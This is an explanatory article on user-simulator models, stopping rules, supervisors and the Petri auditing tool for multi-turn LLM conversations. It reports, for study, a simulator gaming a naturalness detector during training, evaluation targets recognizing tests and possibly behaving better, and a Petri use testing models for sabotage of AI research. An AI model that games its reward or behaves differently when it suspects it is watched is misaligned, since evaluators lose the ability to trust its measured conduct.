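| Write the patient's words in a separate field. | ReUST and the Salesforce format both do this, so that the program can pass on the message alone. |
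| When you have a Thursday time without a fee, or the receptionist has refused three times, say goodbye once and mark the call as finished. | Bad endings made up 21% of the failures that Mehri and colleagues found. The limit of three refusals is untested. |

The notes matter most when the receptionist offers Thursday at 15:30 for $25 and asks whether to book it. The driver should record that it is the patient, that it asked for Thursday, and that the receptionist offered a suitable time but with a fee. The time is then settled and the fee is still open, so the next step is to accept the time and refuse the fee. A driver that noted only "Thursday: available" would have no record of the fee, just as the driver that kept ordering taxis had no record of a fact it needed.

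This call should be over within eight messages. In a longer call, the program can reinsert the whole prompt from time to time and delete it after the next reply. Restating the prompt this way slowed the students' decline by about a third. The developer should also run the call with a receptionist that answers only "done" or "not possible", because one that repeats the day, the time and the fee can make a forgetful driver look reliable.

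## Can a model be trained to lead a conversation as a person would?

A prompt can keep a driver on task. But when a developer uses the driver in place of customers to test an assistant, the test is useful only if real customers would have produced a similar result. Chat models told to play a customer mostly follow the goal, but they write long, polite messages that give the assistant everything it needs. Models trained on real users' messages sound much more like people, but they drift off task or stop before stating their request. UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026, both stays on task and sounds like a person in a little under half of its conversations, by its developers' own fairly generous measure.

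### How a simulated customer tests an assistant

Much of the evidence comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. GPT-4 received a customer's instructions as its system prompt and talked to the assistant under test. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each would save. Her instructions also say that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The simulated customer sees the assistant's messages but not its database calls, and ends the conversation by writing a stop marker.

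A program then computes the score:

*r* = *r*_action × *r*_output

The first factor is 1 if the shop's database ends up in exactly the right state, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain the required facts, which for Mei Davis are the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. This scoring works only if the instructions allow a single correct outcome, so the team ran the tasks repeatedly and reworded any instruction that allowed more than one.

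The program never checks the customer. The assistant therefore gets the blame, or the credit, for whatever the simulator does.

### Mistakes on the customer's side

For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), human annotators marked the customer's errors in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both roles. Some were harmless, and others made the task impossible.

| Tasks | Conversations with any simulator error | Conversations with an error that made the task impossible |
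|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Online shop | 40% | 12% |
| Phone support | 16% | 6% |

If 12% of the shop conversations fail whatever the assistant does, a perfect assistant would score 88%. The phone-support customer did better, probably because it had a simulated phone to operate. When the assistant asked about airplane mode, the customer could check the phone instead of inventing an answer. But the 6% comes from a small sample, three conversations out of 50.

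Simulator errors can also raise a score. *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated customers that took shortcuts, for example by disclosing information in a way their instructions were not meant to allow, yet the database still ended up correct. In the worst combination of method and model, 64.7% of the flawed conversations counted as successes.

Errors are far rarer in several newer tests. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found errors that broke the task in only 4 of 194 conversations, and a manual review for *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found 4 wrong replies out of 312. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the simulated customer broke the rules of the exchange in 4 of 50 tasks. A clearer prompt, which set out the order of the customer's actions and when to hand back to the assistant, eliminated these violations. But a simulator that makes no such mistakes can still be much easier to deal with than a real customer.

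### Simulated customers against real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The assistant was always GPT-5.2, whether the customer was a person or a model. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose chat models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations.

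The transcripts suggest why. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People held information back until the assistant asked for it, and some complained ("This is ridiculous"). The simulators tended to give the details at once and to change course politely when something went wrong.

Asking a model to behave more like a person did not solve this. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a prompt based on their findings. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test covered only 50 tasks and one prompt, so a better prompt may exist.

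By contrast, the assistant scored lower with four models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor instruction following, not their realism, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that a simulator is closer to a real customer. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

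Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the score also depends on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o, as the shop's assistant, succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The team then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. These tasks included three for each number of successes, from zero to five, that GPT-4o had achieved in five simulated runs, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%.

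Those two averages are close, but the results for single levels are not. On the tasks that GPT-4o had never completed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those it had completed three times out of five, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. The team summarised the gaps as

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|,

where *h*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at level *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For Americans *E* was 15.1 percentage points.

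Part of the 15.1 points would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs both set the difficulty level and served as the simulated result. If GPT-4o completes a task one time in five on average, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs, and the task would then have a simulated success rate of zero. A second batch of simulated runs would show how much is due to chance.

Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem. GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap remained after the team allowed for age, education and experience with AI. The simulated results were also further from the second group's, with an *E* of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for the first group. A developer who tests only with a simulator would miss the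 gap in success rates.

In both studies, the people were paid to play a customer from written instructions. A real customer whose own money is at stake may be less patient or remember the details better.

### Training on the user's half of the conversation

*Flipping the Dialogue*, the source of the insistence tests for drivers, argues that a developer should train a separate model for the user's side, and gives UserLM-8B as an example. The team trained it from Meta's Llama 3 8B base model on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, and the model was trained to predict each of the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. It also had to predict an end marker after the assistant's last answer, so a conversation with three user messages gave four training examples.

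The summaries were deliberately vague because a model that receives every detail can simply copy it out. They still included a goal, since a model without one cannot be steered towards a task. The base model also gave better results than the version already trained as an assistant, which fits the idea that assistant training makes a model worse at playing a user.

To see how well the result matched real users, the team measured *perplexity* on messages from a different collection:

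PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)),

where *P* is the probability the model gave to each token that the user actually wrote. UserLM-8B scored 7.4 and the chat version of Llama 3 8B scored 36.3. Roughly speaking, UserLM-8B was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones, and the chat model as if among 36.

UserLM-8B was also far better at ending a conversation where the real user had ended it. It passed the two insistence tests about 94% of the time, while GPT-4o passed them 39% and 71% of the time.

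The team then used UserLM-8B to test GPT-4o on 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The team considers the lower score more realistic, but no people took part in that comparison. UserLM-8B often added demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. It also conveyed less of the required information than the prompted models, so GPT-4o may have failed some tasks because it was not given all the requirements.

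*CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a later comparison, suggests that such mistakes matter a great deal. An assistant on τ²-bench succeeded in 61% of conversations with people and 22% with a UserLM simulator. The user caused 21% of the failures with people and 75% of those with UserLM. When the researchers left out failures caused by the user or the test environment, the success rates were 75% with people and 70% with UserLM, so those failures accounted for most of the 39-point gap.

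### UserLM-2.0: rewarding both at once

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) treat a model like UserLM-8B as a starting point in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They used a larger edition of WildChat and dropped every conversation with only one user message, which left 199,249 conversations. Language models wrote a short statement of each user's intent and a more detailed list of *sub-goals*, the separate pieces of information the user had conveyed. The team first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the users' messages, much as before.

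Reinforcement learning came next. For each intent, the model held eight conversations with Qwen3.5-9B, a small assistant, and wrote at most five messages in each. A program scored the conversations, and training made the messages in the better ones more likely. The score was

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Quality | 0 if the simulator copies its intent word for word, repeats an earlier message word for word or slips into the assistant's role; otherwise 1 |
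| Coverage | The share of sub-goals that its messages convey, from 0 to 1 |
| Naturalness | 1 if a detector gives the user's messages a probability above one half of coming from a real person; otherwise 0 |
| Termination | 0.2 for ending after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 for ending too early, 0 for not ending |

Suppose the simulator conveys three of four sub-goals, passes as natural and then ends the conversation. Its reward is 1 × (0.75 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.55. If it had also slipped into the assistant's role, quality would be 0 and so would the reward.

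The simulator received only the short intent, but an LLM judge measured coverage against the detailed list. To score well, the simulator had to add the kind of detail a real user would give, not just paraphrase the intent.

The formula weights naturalness heavily. A conversation that passes the detector but conveys only half the sub-goals and ends too early scores 1.3, while one that conveys every sub-goal and ends properly but fails the detector scores 1.2. If the detector has an exploitable weakness, training could therefore move the simulator far from the intended behavior.

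### Why the detector had to keep changing

The detector was a small language model with 395 million parameters. The team trained it on pairs of conversations with the same intent, one real and one simulated. They gave it the intent and the user's messages but left out the assistant's, because differences between assistants would have revealed which conversation was real.

At first the team trained the simulator only once. Within 75 training steps, it reached the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages and fewer of them. Its messages had settled into a narrow range of lengths that the detector accepted, and the reward did not penalize it for staying in that range.

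The UserLM-2.0 team retrained the detector every 25 steps. Half of its new examples came from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones. If the simulator came to rely on a trick, conversations that used it soon appeared in the detector's training data labeled "simulated", and the trick stopped working. Keeping older examples presumably made it harder for the simulator to go back to an old trick.

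When the model was trained with the fixed detector, only 11.3% of its conversations passed the study's naturalness test. Two versions that used an LLM judge instead of the detector reached 14.0% and 24.5%. A version with no naturalness reward reached 42.0%, so training with a badly chosen measure of naturalness was worse than training with none. UserLM-2.0 reached 71.8%.

### How good is the result?

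Gul and colleagues tested the simulators on 2,000 intents, each with one to seven sub-goals. They called a conversation *valid* if it met the quality conditions, contained an end marker, conveyed at least 80% of the sub-goals and passed as natural. All figures are percentages.

| User | Coverage | Passes as natural | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
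| SFTUser-14B | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

The best competing model was SFTUser-14B, an earlier model trained on WildChat users, which scored 14.1%. The 18.4-point lead that the paper reports over the next-best model is measured against UserLM-2.0's own starting point, which scored 27.8%.

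UserLM-2.0's pacing was also closer to a person's. Real users conveyed 56% of their sub-goals in the first message, while two prompted assistants conveyed 70 to 77%. Real users needed 34 words per sub-goal, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

UserLM-2.0 produces fewer valid conversations as tasks get harder. The share was 91% with one sub-goal, 50% with three, and 13% with seven. With seven sub-goals, 82% of real users' conversations were valid, and no earlier simulator reached 1%.

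The naturalness figure needs the most caution. The team used three detectors. They trained one separately for each simulator and another on the output of all of them, and the third was Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. A conversation passed if any one of the three rated it at least as likely to be human as not. These are the average scores, where 100 means certainly human:

| User | Detector trained for that simulator | Detector trained on all simulators | Pangram |
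|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised only the Pangram score, and the conversations became easier to tell from real ones on the other two detectors. UserLM-2.0 averaged 9.4 on the strictest detector, so at most 18.8% of its conversations can have scored 50 or more there. The 71.8% figure therefore depends heavily on the rule that one pass is enough. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 0.3 on its own version of that detector, so UserLM-2.0 is still more natural by any of these measures. The clearest gain from reinforcement learning was in following the task.

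Training and testing both used Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant, and the simulator might behave differently with a more capable or more erratic one. Five messages are also too few to show the late failures that other experiments found in long conversations. WildChat contains only chats, so UserLM-2.0 was not trained on tasks such as booking a room or operating a phone.

### Rewarding a steady character

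Reinforcement learning can also target a different fault. Chat models that play a patient with depression often seem cured after a few kind words from the therapist. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to play patients, students and chat partners who stay in character. The reward came from an LLM judge, which compared each message *r*ₜ with the description *P* of the character and returned 1 if they were consistent and 0 if not. Over a conversation of *T* messages, the score is

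*C* = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ).

Training raised this score by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and the score stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

The team also defined two measures that they did not use as rewards. One checks whether a message contradicts anything the character said earlier, and the other checks whether questions about the character would still get the same answers.

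A model can score high on consistency and still lead a conversation badly, since a character that repeated the same complaint in every message would be perfectly consistent. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may also penalize justified change. A patient whom the therapist has helped ought to sound different by the end. In the dental call, the reward would train the model to keep sounding like a patient, but not to get Ana Ruiz's appointment moved unless her description included that goal.

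### Rewarding the course of a whole conversation

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, September 2026) compares each simulated conversation with one that a real customer had. The data came from a mobile app where businesses' service agents try to get customers to leave their contact details. Before each reply, the simulator writes a short reason and a score for how willing the customer is at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had added such scores to the real conversations.

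After ordinary training on 8,040 real conversations, reinforcement learning rewarded the simulator for ending with the same willingness as the real customer and for getting there in a similar way. The second part of the reward was

*R* = η exp(−α (*D* + β |*T*′ − *T*|) / *T*),

where *T* and *T*′ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, *D* is the difference between their willingness scores, and α and β set how strict the comparison is. The factor η lowers the reward if the simulated customer's willingness hardly ever changes.

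To compute *D*, the program first stretches the two sequences of scores to line them up. Suppose the real customer's willingness went 2, 3, 4 and the simulated customer's went 2, 2, 3, 4. Comparing them message by message would give two mismatches. After stretching, the real customer's first score matches both of the simulated 2s, so *D* is zero and only the penalty for one extra message remains.

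About 51% of the real customers left their details. The simulated rate was 50.5% for the larger TRACER model, 5.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance. TRACER predicted the individual customer's decision correctly 79% of the time, compared with 51 to 58% for prompted models. With imitation alone, before reinforcement learning, the simulated customers left their details in only 12% of conversations. Reinforcement learning without multi-turn conversations brought accuracy on individual decisions to 74%, so learning from whole conversations added about five points.

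Human judges then read pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 49.5% of the time with TRACER, which is no better than guessing, and more than 98% of the time with general chat models. This test is easier to pass than UserLM-2.0's strictest one, because a detector trained on TRACER's output might find patterns that people miss.

The customers in this study mostly respond to a sales agent who is trying to persuade them. TRACER is therefore better evidence that a model can be trained to react as people do than that it can be trained to lead a conversation.

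The TRACER team also checked whether the simulator would rank assistants as people do. People played the customer in 100 situations with each of seven assistants. The assistants' ranking by success rate in these tests correlated with TRACER's ranking at 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement. A developer choosing between two receptionists may need the right order more than the exact scores. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

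### Looking for difficult customers

Some developers want to know how an assistant copes with difficult customers. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for such customers without training a model. Their program, StressSim, repeatedly rewrites the instructions for choosing the simulated customer's next move and keeps the versions that make the assistant fail most. The customer might reveal a detail late or keep pressing an unresolved point. LLM judges reject any conversation in which the customer withholds necessary information or stops pursuing the goal.

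Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash completed a shop task in all four attempts 32% of the time with an ordinary simulated customer and 10% of the time with StressSim's customers. Because StressSim searches for the worst valid customer for each task, the 10% is a poor guide to how often Gemini would fail with ordinary shoppers, but developers can use the transcripts to see which customers Gemini cannot yet handle.

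## What can supervisors, stopping rules and rewinding add?

Prompts and training change what the driver writes, but the program that passes messages between the two models can also control the conversation. It can end the exchange, let a supervisor redirect it, or return to an earlier point and try again. This can help even when a driver recognizes a problem but can't escape it, as with the CAMEL pairs that recognized they were stuck in a loop of goodbyes but continued it.

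### Four stopping rules

Each of the common rules for ending a conversation can fail in its own way.

| Rule | Stops too early when | Stops too late when |
|---|---|---|
| End marker: the driver writes an agreed string | the driver believes the task is done and it isn't | the driver never writes the marker |
| Turn limit: the program counts messages | a slow conversation is still getting somewhere | a loop began long before the limit |
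| Repetition check: the program compares new messages with earlier ones | repeating a request would have worked | the models go in circles in fresh words |
| Outside judge: another model reads the transcript | the judge accepts a false claim of success | the judge misses a real success or a hopeless case |

Suppose the receptionist in the dental call answers, "Let me see what I can do about the fee." If the driver treats this as a yes, it writes the end marker and hangs up with the fee still in place. A limit of three messages would cut off the original call just before the receptionist waives the fee. Ana Ruiz's prompt lets the receptionist refuse three times, so a repetition check that ends the call at the second identical exchange would stop it while the driver still had a try left.

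A program that looks for repeated phrases also misses some loops. It might find few repeats in the circular but coherent endings of Claude Mythos Preview's free conversations. Only a turn limit is certain to end a conversation, so every setup needs one, alongside other rules that can end the conversation sooner. CAMEL combined an end marker with limits in this way.

### What a late stop costs

CAMEL capped its conversations because the models reread the whole history before each message. With *n* messages of *L* tokens each, the two models together reread

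*L* × (0 + 1 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *L* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

tokens. With 200-token messages, 40 messages require 200 × 780 = 156,000 tokens of rereading, although the conversation itself is only 8,000 tokens long. The first 20 messages account for 38,000 of that. If the models fall into a loop at message 20 and only a limit of 40 stops them, about three quarters of the rereading goes into the loop.

A supervisor that reads the whole transcript after every message would read another 164,000 tokens over the same conversation. Checking only every fourth message lowers this to 44,000, and also reading only the latest four messages at each check lowers it to 8,000. The monitor in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* used such a short window. But a supervisor with a short window cannot detect that the patient and the receptionist already had the same argument ten messages ago.

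### How common are repetition and bad endings?

In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems of several models, which has categories for both problems. It distinguishes 14 kinds of failure and draws on more than 1,600 records of runs from seven frameworks (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026, *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) prints the taxonomy with a rate for each kind, including 15.7% for repeated steps, 12.4% for failing to recognize that it is time to stop, and 6.2% for stopping too early. These look like shares of all recorded failures rather than of runs, because the same paper found repetition in well over half of one model's runs.

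Repetition is often harmless. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Sebin and colleagues, who include some of MAST's developers, examined 310 attempts by three models to diagnose computer outages. Over 90% of the successful runs by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 contained repeated steps, so a strict repetition check would have stopped most of them. Repeating a step can be useful, as when an engineer checks the same reading again after restarting a server.

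Ending at the wrong time was a much worse sign. Kimi's failed runs had 46% more premature endings and 43% more missed endings, apparently compared with its successful runs. The team calls both kinds of failure fatal, though a run that is already going badly may be more likely to end at the wrong time. The distinction between fatal and recoverable failures is also less clear for some other failures. The article describes faulty checking of results as the strongest predictor of failure, but lists it among the recoverable failures.

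These agents were mostly working with tools, and checking a server again may give a different reading. A receptionist usually won't quote a different fee because the patient asks again in the same words. Repetition is therefore probably a worse sign in a conversation than in a repair job. A developer can allow for exceptions by having the program wait until the third or fourth repeat before acting.

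Using a stronger model may not solve the problem of when to stop. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with the much larger GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks. The small models repeated steps more often in their failed runs, but all three models missed the right moment to stop about equally often.

Sebin and colleagues recommend putting loop detection and stopping conditions outside the model. They report that, in the best cases from earlier tests, better prompts improved performance by 15.6%, while structural changes, such as adding an agent to summarize progress or using fixed rules to enforce an ending, improved it by 53%.

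MAST also leaves out many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) tried to classify 50 randomly chosen failures with it and judged that 39 fit none of its categories, though MAST made finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems in which the agents share a workspace, and argues that repeated steps do not arise when each agent has its own context. That may be true of repeated work on a shared task, but the loops between copies of GPT-5.2 and between copies of Claude show that separate message lists don't prevent repetition in conversation.

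### When the judge is wrong

With an outside judge, there is no need to rely on the driver's report that the task is done. But the judge has to recognize success, and Suvarna and colleagues found that small models are bad at this. For each task in a set, they collected 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B and asked three models to pick the attempt most likely to have worked. On one task, only one attempt had worked. Qwen rated 31 of the 32 as successes, so its pick was no better than a random one, while GLM-5.2 picked the attempt that worked.

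Across 100 tasks, an attempt picked at random succeeded 42.0% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Qwen's picks reached 54.2% and GLM's 64.6%, so even the better judge achieved only about half of the possible improvement over random choice. The judges read a record of each attempt but could not run their own tests.

A program should check the result directly where it can, for example by looking in the dental practice's records. For outages, Sebin and colleagues similarly advise counting a run as successful only if the alarm has actually cleared. The judge then only has to assess whether the driver kept its role.

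### A supervisor with two ledgers

A supervisor can also redirect a conversation that is going badly. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early design from Microsoft in which a lead model, the *Orchestrator*, directed four helpers that browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. Most of them ran on GPT-4o. The paper likens the Orchestrator directing the web-browsing helper to telephone support, where one party knows what to do but can only tell the other to do it.

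The Orchestrator kept two written records. The *task ledger* contained the facts it had been given, the facts it still had to look up or work out, its educated guesses, and a plan. The *progress ledger* contained its answers to five questions, which it answered again before every step:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
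5. What should that agent do?

A counter went up by one whenever the answers indicated a loop or a lack of progress. Once the counter passed two, the Orchestrator stopped giving instructions, reviewed what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updated the task ledger and wrote a new plan. All the agents then cleared their contexts and started on it. If the team reached its limit on attempts or time, the Orchestrator gave its best guess.

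This design tolerates brief repetition. A patient whose first refusal gets no result can refuse again, and the program steps in only if the call has stalled several times. The new plan might be to ask for the practice manager, or for a Thursday in another week. Clearing the contexts also removes the failed exchanges, which the models might otherwise imitate, while the lessons from the failed attempt stay in the ledger.

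Fourney and colleagues tested how much the ledgers mattered by replacing the Orchestrator with a simple model that only chose who should act next. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code, fell by 31%. The replacement lacked ledgers, a plan, loop detection and any way to give explicit instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of loop detection. The full system did relatively better on hard tasks than on easy ones. The team suspects that the extra machinery helps in long tasks but creates new chances for error in short ones, which is a reason not to build an Orchestrator for a call of four messages.

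### What newer systems do

Later systems keep the ledgers but rely less on a model's own judgment of its progress. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a lead model still writes a progress ledger every round, but it agrees on a plan with the user first and needs the user's approval to replace it.

*MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, stores its task list outside the conversation. Each entry has a number, a description, an owner and a status, and ordinary software checks that all four are present. The lead model consults the list instead of relying on its memory of a long exchange. The design is also meant to keep agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made, since a status field leaves less room for vagueness than a paragraph does.

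*Maat* (2026) goes further and leaves supervision to fixed rules. When one agent hands work to another, a program checks that the required fields are present and that names and details still match. It can also halt a run that appears unhealthy. In the dental call, such rules could catch a patient's note that gives Thursday when the booking says Tuesday. They are less suited to the problem of echoing. *Maat* includes a check on whether an agent has stayed within its declared role, but acknowledges that there is little public evidence for this check so far. Its list of the MAST failures it addresses describes what the design should cover, not measured results.

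### A manager made from the same model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows what can go wrong when the supervisor is another chat model. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase it lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase Anthropic gave it a "CEO" named Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. Seymour Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back through a shared channel.

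Under the manager, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. It turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price of an item, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. The net effect is unclear because Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts.

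The two models sometimes kept talking through the night. Staff would wake to find that a discussion of the business had turned into messages about "eternal transcendence". In one message, the manager celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius repeated the manager's phrases under a heading that announced an ultimate final confirmation. Anthropic notes the similarity to the "spiritual bliss" pattern in Claude's free conversations. These models had a shop to run, but probably few customers wrote to them overnight, and nothing closed the channel between them. A rule that paused the channel until the next order or customer message would have prevented most of this.

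The shop did begin to make money in the second phase, perhaps "in spite of the CEO", as Anthropic puts it. But Claudius had also moved to newer models and could now look up what it had paid for each item, search for suppliers with a web browser and keep records on customers. There was no comparable shop without a manager, so the manager's effect remains uncertain. Anthropic gives more credit to procedures. Before quoting a price or a delivery date for a new product, Claudius had to check both with its research tools, which made its prices higher and its delivery dates more realistic.

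The manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to both agents running on the same model. When an employee proposed locking in a price for onions to be delivered in January, both agents supported the idea. Another employee had to point out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A supervisor can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Another agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the agent's clearly separate job.

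Firmer prompting eventually stopped the manager's nightly rambling, though Anthropic doesn't give the wording.

### Going back and trying another line

A program that stores the message lists can also restore an earlier version of them. Petri, a tool for testing how models behave, uses this to let a driver explore several versions of one conversation. Anthropic released it in October 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, and version 3.0 came out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

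In Petri, the driver is called the auditor and the respondent the target. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how a test runs. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, a few sentences about the situation to test. The auditor plans a scenario from it, writes the target's system prompt, defines any tools the target may use and sends the first message. After each reply, the auditor writes the next message or makes up the result of a tool the target has tried to use. The conversation continues until the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit.

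The auditor can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point. In one published example, it plays a user who shows early signs of mania and asks for help with a rash plan. If the target advises the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can rewind and describe the plan more mildly, to see whether the target still urges caution when the warning signs are less obvious. Rewinding removes the abandoned messages from the target's history but not from the auditor's. If the two models exchange 20 messages, the auditor rewinds ten, and they exchange ten more, the target's history contains 20 messages and the auditor's contains 30.

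This gives a cleaner comparison than two separate conversations, because everything before the branch is identical. A developer could use it to try five ways of asking the dental receptionist for the waiver, each starting when the receptionist first mentions the fee.

Going back repeatedly also makes rare behavior easier to find, which affects how to read the results. If a target gives way 10% of the time at a certain point, five independent tries will catch it at least once with a probability of

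1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

An auditor that learns from each failed attempt should do even better. If the target produces the behavior the auditor was seeking after several attempts, the test therefore shows that the behavior is possible, but not how often it would occur with ordinary users.

When the conversation is over, a judge model reads the transcript, with the branches marked, and scores the target from 1 to 10 on traits such as sycophancy. It must cite particular messages to justify each score. The judge also scores the test itself on whether the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario, whether the conversation got stuck in a loop, and how realistic it looked. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores before trusting the target's scores, since an auditor can lose track of its goal like any other driver. Later releases of version 3 can also show the auditor how many turns it has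 left, but this is off by default.

Rewinding might also repair an ordinary conversation. If the driver starts to talk like the receptionist, the program could delete that message and have the driver write another. Unlike a correction, a rewind leaves no slip in the history for the driver to copy. The swapped histories in *TurnFlow* suggest this could help. Petri doesn't test this use, though, and rewinding works only before anyone outside the program has acted on the message. The program can't undo a payment or make a real receptionist forget what the caller said.

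### Targets that notice the test

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) came with 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new. Two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each ran every seed once per target, producing 362 transcripts for each target. Three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. That is enough to compare models' average scores, but each target had only two conversations per seed, so a result on a single seed could easily be due to chance.

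A bigger problem is that many capable models recognize a test and may behave better than they would with real users. Some clues come from the auditor's writing, such as a user who acts implausibly or a temptation that is too obvious. Others are part of the scenario, since a test of whether a model abuses its authority has to give it unusual authority.

Anthropic tried two remedies for the avoidable clues. Staff rewrote the seeds with more background, such as specific names and places, so that the auditor had less to invent. They also added a *realism classifier*, a model that checks everything the auditor is about to send and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. For Claude models, the rate at which targets mentioned being in a test fell by a median of 21.7% with the rewritten seeds, 37.2% with the classifier, and 47.3% with both. If the two had worked independently, the combined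 reduction would have been about 51%, so their effects overlap only a little.

The classifier is a kind of supervisor that other setups could use. It acts before the message goes out, so a message it rejects never reaches the target's history. The same method could hold back a patient's offer to waive a fee. If the checking model refuses to answer, Petri sends the message anyway so the test can continue.

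The 47.3% covers only what targets wrote in their reasoning. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the remedies reduce this unstated recognition. The remedies made the tests more realistic, but they also led several targets to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. Staff who read the transcripts found that some targets had overlooked the opportunity, which now came later and among routine details. A lower score can therefore mean either that the target behaved well or that it didn't notice the opportunity to act.

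Another approach is to replace the invented surroundings with real ones. In coding tests, an LLM judge compared Petri transcripts with transcripts of real sessions and picked the one that looked more realistic. It picked Petri's 4.6% of the time. Anthropic reports that this rose to 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and program code. If the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart, it would pick Petri's about 50% of the time.

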